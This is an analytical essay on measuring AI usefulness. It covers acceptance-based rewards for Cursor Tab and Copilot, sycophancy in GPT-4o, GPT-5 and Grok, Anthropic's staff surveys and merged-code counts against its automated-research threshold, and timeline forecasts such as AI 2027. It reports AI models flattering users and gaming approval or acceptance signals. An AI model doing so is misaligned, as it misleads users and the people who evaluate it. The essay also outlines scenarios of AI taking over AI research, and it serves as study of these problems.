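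Cursor had already trained Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether people accepted its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

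So the model gains by showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Users benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that the amount of useful code Tab wrote rose by 28%.

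The same calculation applies to GitHub's figures for a similar Copilot feature. In its November 2025 release, suggestions appeared 24.5% less often and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total. GitHub trained this model using another AI model as the judge, but still used acceptance, along with how often people hid suggestions and how long they waited, to decide which version to release.

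GitHub's *The road to better completions* also describes the drawback of aiming for acceptance. The original Copilot was built to maximise its acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code, and a newer model raised that number by 20%. But an early version of that model's training led to long suggestions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

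The signals these companies use differ in how much they depend on a user's impression.

| Signal | What it mainly records | How it could improve without more help |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Felt helpfulness | The answer flatters the user |
| Accepted suggestion | Felt helpfulness within seconds | The tool shows only easy suggestions |
| Fewer dissatisfied messages | Felt helpfulness, sometimes after trying the code | Users miss faults or give up without complaining |
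| Daily return | Habit and enjoyment as well as usefulness | People come back for praise or company |
| Code that stays in the project | A result, if someone has checked the code | Nobody reads the code closely |

Whether programmers keep the code is the best of these signals because they have had more time to find out if it works. But it doesn't show how long the job would have taken without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, since users will judge finished work instead of single edits. That should help users judge quality, though not necessarily time saved.

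### Testing and later models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test models for sycophancy before release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, said the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. The post didn't describe those measures, and it still treated users coming back to ChatGPT as a sign that the product was useful.

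For GPT-5, released the same month, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores from an offline test, in which lower is better: 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

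The real conversations make this stronger evidence than the offline test alone. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score, so a lower score was partly a sign that the training had worked, as high approval had been in April. If the same kind of grader scored the answers in training and in the trials, it would have missed any flattery in the trials that it had missed in training.

OpenAI also kept using live feedback. GPT-5 came with a router that chooses a model for each request. OpenAI trained the router continuously on users' preferences, on when they switched models and on measured correctness. Correctness is at least one signal that doesn't depend on what users like.

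Some users disliked the change in tone and found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, its fans protested, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily (Fortune, 2026). The protests of such a small group are weak evidence of what most people prefer, but a company that judges models by approval and return visits has a reason to bring some of the warmth back.

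Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next but hasn't disappeared. In blind comparisons in November 2025, users preferred xAI's Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time. But Grok 4.1 was also more sycophantic by xAI's own measure. It scored 0.19 with extended reasoning, up from 0.07 for Grok 4, according to The Decoder, and 0.23 without extended reasoning, according to Gizmodo. Grok 4.1 also did well on tests of creative writing and emotional intelligence, so users may have preferred it for those reasons. As with GPT-4o, xAI couldn't have learned from the preference figure alone that sycophancy had increased.

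## Anthropic's staff surveys and code counts as evidence of faster AI research

When AI speeds up the people who build AI, the next model may arrive sooner and speed them up further. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, so the company has to estimate how much its models help its own staff. In 2026, its research staff estimated their speedup at about 4 times and its engineers merged 8 times as much code as before, but the company judged that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress.

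### The threshold in the safety policy

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research with it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic explains in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that accompanies the model) that only acceleration caused by AI counts. A doubling from hiring more people or buying more chips wouldn't cross the threshold.

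The policy's February 2026 version described the acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. If it had meant productivity, a survey in which staff reported a fourfold speedup would have put the company well past the threshold.

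An earlier version of the policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of that model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

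### Surveys about replacing a researcher

Some of that judgement came from small staff surveys. Anthropic listed one among its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and relied on another for Opus 4.6. Two later surveys were about Mythos Preview, and a separate 2025 study covered engineers' general use of Claude.

| Survey | People | Question | Answer | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 132 | How much AI raised their productivity | 50% | Claude was doing more work by itself |
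| Opus 4.6 | 16 | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up; one never answered directly | Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold |
| Mythos Preview, small survey | 18 | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher | One said it already could; four gave it a 50% chance with three more months of work on its tools | It did not cross the threshold |
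| Mythos Preview, large poll | 130 | How much more they produced than they would without AI | Median of about 4 times | The true figure was somewhat lower |

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the Opus 4.6 survey, which was Anthropic's main evidence about that model. One is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low.

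Five of the 16 people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Because Anthropic followed up only with people who had rated the model highly, it could correct overestimates but not underestimates.

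Anthropic also told staff, in the survey's title and opening lines, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could make people understate what the model could do. But in METR's first trial, developers overstated how much AI helped them. So a staff survey can be wrong in either direction, depending on what it asks and how people think their answers will be used.

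METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

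For Mythos Preview, Anthropic suspected that the five favourable answers would become less favourable if it discussed them with staff, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold those discussions. It gave more weight to its experience of using the model every day, and concluded that Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The Anthropic card gives examples of the model's mistakes, including a tutorial in which a user found four factual errors, but these examples don't measure how much faster the model made people.

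### Surveys about productivity

The surveys that asked about productivity seem to show a rapid rise. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the 132 engineers in the 2025 study reported a 50% productivity boost, or 1.5 times the baseline. The 16 people in the Opus 4.6 survey estimated boosts of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times the baseline. The large March 2026 poll for Mythos Preview had a median of about 4 times.

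Better models probably explain part of this rise, but the surveys weren't designed to be compared. They covered different groups, and a mean can be very different from a median. If only one of the 16 people reported a 700% gain, leaving out that answer would lower the mean gain from 152% to about 115%.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives more details of the March poll. Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams to compare their output when using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model. They were supposed to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

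That condition matters because people also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped (task substitution). In the 2025 study, such work made up 27% of what engineers did with AI. Anthropic also describes an engineer who oversaw more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026. The engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but without Claude, no one would have spent four years on those fixes. If the poll's respondents followed the instruction, they left out savings like this, but they may not have separated the two kinds of work carefully.

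Anthropic expected the true speedup in March to be somewhat below 4 times. It noted that many respondents may not have thought hard about the question's subtleties and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate AI's help. It still found the overall result plausible, because a significant share of its technical staff seemed to be doing their main work several times as fast.

The April system card had earlier reported the 4-times figure, but said only that it was the approximate average given by technical staff, without stating what they were asked or how many answered. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt criticised this account and argued that the figure would be alarming under one interpretation and unremarkable under others.

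The alarming interpretation is what he calls serial labour acceleration. This is how much faster Anthropic's employees would have to do everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, to make up for losing all the company's AI tools. The standard is demanding because some of the tasks that AI makes 4 times as fast may matter little.

Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was 1.55 times. He thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would also give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. Both are guesses by an informed outsider, not measurements. He suggested asking people who understood the different definitions well, even if that made the sample less representative. Such people might answer the right question, but they would still have to imagine working without AI.

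### Anthropic's evidence that progress had not doubled

In April 2026, Anthropic accepted the 4-times figure as consistent with its experience but estimated that AI had made overall progress less than twice as fast. Its main reason was that research also needs computing power to test promising ideas in large experiments. If researchers have ideas faster but can't run experiments faster, they may wait longer for results.

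The company also checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it. Anthropic acknowledged that it looked mainly at favourable claims, so the check was more likely to find exaggeration than overlooked contributions.

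Anthropic also has a measure that doesn't depend on what staff believed about their speed. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index and tracks how the index changes from one leading model to the next. With Mythos Preview, the index began to climb between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the bend in the trend. In interviews, the people responsible for the advances behind the faster climb told Anthropic that they had made them without much help from the models available at the time, which suggests that the change wasn't a sign of AI speeding up AI research. The company said it couldn't publish the details.

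Anthropic also argued that any acceleration up to Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so it wouldn't show what Mythos Preview itself could do. Greenblatt objected that this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

Claude Mythos 5, the next leading model, allowed a better test. If AI had started a feedback loop, Mythos 5 should have risen further above the old trend than Mythos Preview did. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that both models were above the trend by a similar amount, and takes this as evidence against compounding acceleration. But the test could easily miss a moderate speedup, because the two models' scores have overlapping 95% intervals. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), and the best Mythos Preview version scored 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8).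 One new model is also too few to establish a trend.

In the same card, the company concluded that AI assistance was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress. It said AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. The company based this conclusion partly on internal measures that it mostly kept private for competitive reasons, so outsiders can check only part of the argument. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again found that its model did not cross the threshold.

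### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's count of merged code, or code added to the company's shared codebase, doesn't depend on how fast people feel they are working. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code.

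Anthropic gives the baseline period as 2021–2025 in one place and as 2024 in another. Output was level until 2025, so a 2024 baseline should give about the same increase as a 2021–2024 baseline. Including 2025, when output was already rising, would raise the baseline and would mean that output rose more than eightfold from 2024.

Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts the amount of code and not its quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to inflate the count. Opinions among its staff differ, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, some of the earlier growth came with a drop in quality, though these opinions are also self-reports.

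### Kwa's model of researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster research goes when code output rises eightfold. He estimated researcher uplift, which means the same as Greenblatt's serial labour acceleration. He first assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and that AI helped only with coding.

His simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

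Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is the value of the research, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and discussing results, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of other work stays the same and code output rises by a factor of M, the researcher uplift U is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The uplift is well below 8 because a researcher with plenty of code still needs plans, experiments and interpretations.

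Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked, and he said he was very unsure about it. The choice strongly affects the result.

| Share of time on coding before AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 |
| 33% | 2.00 |
| 40% | 2.30 |
| 50% | 2.83 |
| 60% | 3.48 |

If Anthropic's researchers used to spend a third of their time on coding, the same code count would imply an uplift of only 2. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before AI.

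### Why substitution matters so little

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work is 1. This elasticity measures how easily one can take the place of the other. When σ is 0, extra code is useless without more of the other work, as a left shoe is useless without a right one. When σ is high, more of one largely makes up for less of the other.

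Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa also used a more general formula that allows σ to vary. If AI makes coding g times as fast per hour, and researchers divide their time in the most productive way, the uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Anthropic hasn't published g, but it has published the total increase in code, M. Kwa showed that the two are related by

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

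For each value of σ, he could therefore find the coding speed that would produce 8 times as much code, and then the uplift.

| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time on coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ = 0.5, researchers have little use for extra code, so they cut the share of their time spent on coding from 50% to 17%. To produce 8 times as much code, they then need AI to make coding 23.3 times as fast. Spending less time on coding leaves much more for other work, which raises the uplift. If σ = 2, extra code is much more useful, so they spend 83% of their time on coding and need it to be only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount. The uplift is similar in both cases because the larger time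 saving in the first roughly balances the greater usefulness of code in the second.

The balance is this close partly by coincidence. Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when M is e² (about 7.39), and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. If code output had risen 20-fold, the result would be about 18 times as sensitive to σ. Kwa's method may therefore work less well as the code count grows.

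The code count also seems to rule out very low values of σ. If extra code were useless without more of the other work, sensible researchers would put the time they saved on coding into that work. Even if coding took no time at all, they could do only twice as much other work as before, so they would need only twice as much code. Code output had risen eightfold, so Kwa concluded that the extra code must have been somewhat useful. This assumes that people don't write code they have little use for.

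### What could lower the estimate

AI may help much more with low-stakes coding than with high-stakes coding. Kwa modelled this by assuming that if AI speeds up low-stakes coding by a factor of g, it speeds up high-stakes coding by a factor of only g^(1/3). If each kind took half of coding time before AI, low-stakes coding would have to speed up by a factor of 22.6 and high-stakes coding by a factor of 2.8 to produce the total increase. Researcher uplift would then be 2.49. Across the splits of coding time that Kwa considered plausible, uplift ranged from 2.33 to 2.66.

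If AI makes code wordier, the estimate falls further. Kwa could compare tasks done with and without AI for ten developers in METR's first trial, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If the same applied at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be 4.4 times, and the uplift in Kwa's model with two kinds of code would be between 1.84 and 2.08.

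Kwa doubted that wordiness inflated the count by much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he didn't think later models were much wordier, so he attributed most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 to something else. But he recognised that people with very fast tools may stop reading their code, which would give them less reason to keep it short.

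Staff may also write more code that barely matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. He argued that such code must have some value, because people chose to write it when they could have done something else. If AI makes the code less than 25 times as fast to write, it should be worth at least 1/25 as much as the ordinary code they could have written by hand in the time the AI-assisted code would have taken without AI. Because that minimum is low, a large amount of such code could still raise the line count while adding little to the research.

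The argument also fails if researchers misjudge the best use of their time, because all of Kwa's calculations assume that they divide it in the way that produces the most research progress. Someone who overestimates AI's help with code, or enjoys using it, will spend too much time on code. The code count then rises even if research slows down. Code counts are therefore still partly subject to the perception gap, since people's beliefs about AI influence how much code they write.

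Kwa recognised this problem and mentioned METR's first trial, but thought the developers made their mistake partly because they were inexperienced with AI, unlike Anthropic's staff. The trial's data gave little support to inexperience as an explanation for the slowdown, but Anthropic's staff have had far more practice than those developers and have much better tools.

Kwa points out that the 8-times figure is the total amount of code divided by the number of contributors, although Anthropic refers to the typical engineer. A few people could therefore account for much of the increase. Suppose nine of ten contributors write twice as much code as before and the tenth writes 62 times as much. The average increase is 8 times, and the formula gives an uplift of 2.83. Applying the formula to each person instead gives 1.41 for each of the nine and 7.87 for the tenth, an average of 2.06.

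The basic estimate could also be too low. It would rise from 2.83 to 3.22 if AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast. Overall, Kwa thought that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researchers' speed at Anthropic, and that 2.5 was a reasonable central estimate.

Kwa presented the conclusion as his own opinion, and colleagues at METR disagreed with it. Nate Rush, who had co-authored the first trial's paper, found an uplift of 2 plausible but thought Kwa had put too much weight on one measure. Rush suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and an uplift of about 1.6. He was also more concerned than Kwa about which people the count covered. Claude checked Kwa's mathematics, but no second person did. The main disagreement is over how much the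 extra lines are worth, and checking the mathematics can't resolve that.

### From researcher speed to AI progress

A company whose researchers work 2.83 times as fast doesn't make progress 2.83 times as fast if it has the same number of chips. Redwood Research's Greenblatt suggests this rough formula for the speed of AI research:

research speed = researcher uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45

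The exponents add up to one, so doubling both researcher speed and computing power doubles the speed of research. If computing power stays the same, a researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Kwa used this calculation to explain why his estimate was compatible with Anthropic's claim that progress had not doubled. By this formula, research would go twice as fast once researcher uplift reached about 3.5.

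But Greenblatt's calculation has a second step that Kwa's leaves out. Greenblatt thinks that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods, which researchers can develop faster. The remaining third comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't provide. So

speed of AI progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

This reduces 1.77 to 1.51. The second step matters for Anthropic's threshold because the policy concerns how fast AI capabilities improve. With both steps, researcher uplift would have to reach about 5.3 for progress to double.

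Greenblatt also considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies both steps to his guess, Kwa's basic result and the staff poll. Its last column shows how much those other exponents would change the overall figure.

| Researcher uplift | Speed of AI research | Speed of AI progress | Progress with exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.09–1.24 |
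| 2.83 (Kwa's basic result) | 1.77 | 1.51 | 1.24–1.71 |
| 4 (staff poll) | 2.14 | 1.76 | 1.34–2.09 |

A staff estimate of 4 times and a company estimate below 2 can therefore both be right. Even if every respondent in the March poll had judged their speed perfectly, and the figure applied to all their work, Greenblatt's main assumptions would put overall progress at 1.76 times its pace without AI. The gap between the estimates therefore doesn't show that the staff exaggerated or that the company was hiding a doubling. Describing 1.76 as "well short" of 2 is more debatable.

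Anthropic made a stronger claim in April that is harder to reconcile with these formulas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers' uplift to rise about tenfold, from around 4x to around 40x. If the pace of progress is proportional to uplift raised to a fixed power, that power would have to be only about 0.19, and an uplift of 4x would speed up progress by about 30%.

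Greenblatt was very sceptical of this. Under his own formula, an uplift of 40 would increase the pace of progress more than fivefold, although he trusts the formula only for increases below about 30 times. He thought Anthropic might have an unpublished model of AI progress, or might not expect its survey answers to correspond to any precise kind of uplift. The company could cross its threshold at an uplift of 5 or of 40 depending on the model, so the choice of model matters more than the difference between most of the survey results.

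Progress could be fast even below the threshold. Kwa noted that computing power was tripling every year, which by the first formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but he calculated that AI's contribution would only just have doubled the speed of research.

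### Code and output at other companies

Other companies' records can help test whether more code leads to more useful work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on about 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. This estimates the effect of AI if both groups would otherwise have changed similarly. They think this is plausible because the time firms take to approve new software varies for reasons largely unrelated to their growth.

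After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, saved changes by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks and projects rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. The results rule out an increase of more than 12% from agents. Chen and Stratton also estimated how long each task should take and found no sign that finished tasks had become larger, which would have hidden some of the gain.

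They traced the difference to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic also found that human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. It now has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Automated review might let Anthropic turn more of its extra code into finished work than most of the 718 firms could, but people would still have to catch most such bugs.

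These results are still compatible with Kwa's formula. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, 30% more lines should produce 14% more value, just above Chen and Stratton's limit. The 20% rise in saved changes should produce about 10% more, which is within the limit. The study measured the effect of a firm adopting agents, whether or not all its engineers used them, so it can't show what happens when code output rises as much as it did at Anthropic.

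Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a wider gap among individual developers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but developers who used them started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than those without AI. The tools also led to more releases in popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

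With 2.8 times as much coding (a 180% increase) and half of working time spent on code, Kwa's formula would give 67% more value, more than twice the rise in releases. If Anthropic's useful output rose with its code the way releases rose with coding in this study, 8 times as much code would mean an uplift of about 1.7. This is only a rough comparison, because releases vary in how much work they contain and AI research isn't the same as publishing apps. But it gives some support to Rush's view that Kwa's estimate is too high.

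## Forecasts that use reported speedups as inputs

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing all of a company's coding, forecasters can estimate how long researchers would need without AI's help, then divide by how much AI speeds up their research. If the speedup comes from workers' own estimates, errors in those estimates carry over into the predicted date.

### A milestone six years away

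Suppose a milestone is six years away at the pace of research without AI. If AI makes research twice as fast and the speedup stays constant, the milestone arrives in three years. If the true speedup is 1.2, it arrives in five. A forecaster who used a reported speedup of 2 when the true speedup was 1.2 would predict the milestone two years too early.

The error shrinks if the two figures describe how fast people work and the company has a fixed amount of computing power. Greenblatt's rough formula then converts 2 and 1.2 into research speedups of about 1.46 and 1.11, which put the milestone 4.1 and 5.4 years away, respectively.

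A constant speedup is unrealistic, though, because faster research produces better AI tools, which speed up research further. The table shows two ways this feedback might work.

| Speedup today | Speedup stays constant | Speedup climbs to 5 by the milestone | Gain doubles with every 18 months' worth of unaided progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.0 years | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 3.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |

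In the third column, the speedup grows by a steady percentage for each unit of progress and ends at 5 wherever it started. An error in today's speedup therefore shrinks over time, and the two dates are only about eight months apart. In the last column, the gain (the speedup minus one) grows 16-fold by the milestone, from 0.2 to 3.2 or from 1 to 16. A forecaster who overestimates today's speedup then overestimates every later one too, and expects to wait less than half as long as they should.

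### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people within about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast* how they estimated the speed of this change. They use a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of AI software work without AI's help that would produce as much progress as one week with it. The multiplier describes research progress, so it should be lower than the speedup of the researchers themselves.

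| Milestone | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next one | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The forecast fits 118 years of human research into 13 months, so it depends heavily on the speedup multipliers. Halving all of them would double the length of every stage.

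These multipliers are estimates of speedups that nobody had experienced. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached 5 by reasoning that a superhuman coder might make coding about 100 times as fast, while researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The figure of 25 came mostly from surveying AI researchers about hypothetical situations. Those researchers had to imagine the effect of tools that didn't exist, and the developers in METR's study misjudged even the effect of tools they had used for weeks.

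The date of the first milestone also depended on how much AI was already helping in early 2025, an estimate that Kokotajlo and Lifland later lowered. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that their estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was similar to what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. On this measure, progress was most of a year behind AI 2027, largely because the starting estimate had been too high.

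### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced its forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new version. With Lifland's median estimates for every input, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and updates to other estimates each added about a year.

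Part of the two-year change came from correcting a mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would also improve twice as fast permanently. But improvements get harder to find, and companies keep up their pace partly by adding researchers and computing power every year.

Suppose that, in the six-year example, the company's research effort would double every two years without AI, so the sixth year contributes far more than the first. If AI doubled each year's effort, the company would reach the milestone in 4.3 years, not three, because it would get there before the later years in which it would have done most of the work. With a speedup of 1.2, it would take 5.5 years. Correcting the mistake therefore makes the forecast later and less sensitive to an exaggerated speedup.

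The December post cites METR's first trial in a footnote, alongside an Anthropic survey in which researchers reported that AI had more than doubled their productivity. The trial isn't among the reasons given for the five-year change. According to the post, AI was probably speeding up research somewhat, but the amount was unclear.

The model didn't rely much on that amount, because it used METR's "time horizon" to predict when coding would be fully automated. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The listed reasons were faster growth in time horizons and how impressive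 Claude Opus 4.6 was, not reported speedups.

By then, time horizons were becoming hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the test, so the results gave METR little evidence of where the model's limit was.

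### Kwa's simpler model

In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a version with 8 inputs instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI does a fraction f of research tasks almost instantly and people do the rest. Researchers then work

1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as fast as they would without AI. Kwa assumed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which makes the speedup between 1.33 and 2. He described his inputs as "basically educated guesses" taken from other forecasting models and from asking around.

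This speedup had only a modest effect on the forecast date. The date depended more on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much AI has to improve before it can take over more tasks.

Kwa assumed that software was becoming five times as efficient each year and that computing power was growing 2.6-fold, for a combined 13-fold increase. At that rate, and with the middle of his range for how readily better AI leads to more automation, a rough calculation puts the time to go from 25% of tasks automated (a speedup of 1.33) to 50% (a speedup of 2) at about 1.2 years. The forecast date therefore moves about 1.2 years later if the present speedup is 1.33 instead of 2. But going from 50% to 99% takes 2.7 years at one end of his automation range and 7.5 years at the other.

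Kwa suggested that forecasters could estimate the present speedup from trials, records of coding sessions or surveys of staff at AI companies. They could repeat speedup studies over time to learn how readily better AI leads to more automation. If they used staff surveys for the repeated studies too, a change in how much staff exaggerate the speedup would affect one of the most important inputs.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

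In August 2026, the AI Futures Project started giving the most weight to the growth of coding speedups. Kokotajlo had written the previous December that this would be a much better trend to use if someone ran a high-quality study every six months. Nobody had done so, so the group used judgement to combine the available evidence.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the gain from AI grows exponentially. If U is today's coding speedup, D is the number of months the gain takes to double, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20, the wait in months is

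D × log₂(19 ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speedup of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. He treated the speedup of 1.04 from METR's repeat trial as something like a lower limit. He also considered the fourfold speedup in Anthropic's staff survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

| Coding speedup today | Gain doubles every 2 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 5 months |
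|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13 months | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 9 months | 13 months |

The doubling times of 2 and 3.5 months come from staff surveys. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic employees' estimates of their coding speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, a 12-fold increase, or a doubling about every two months. The second survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and adjusting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

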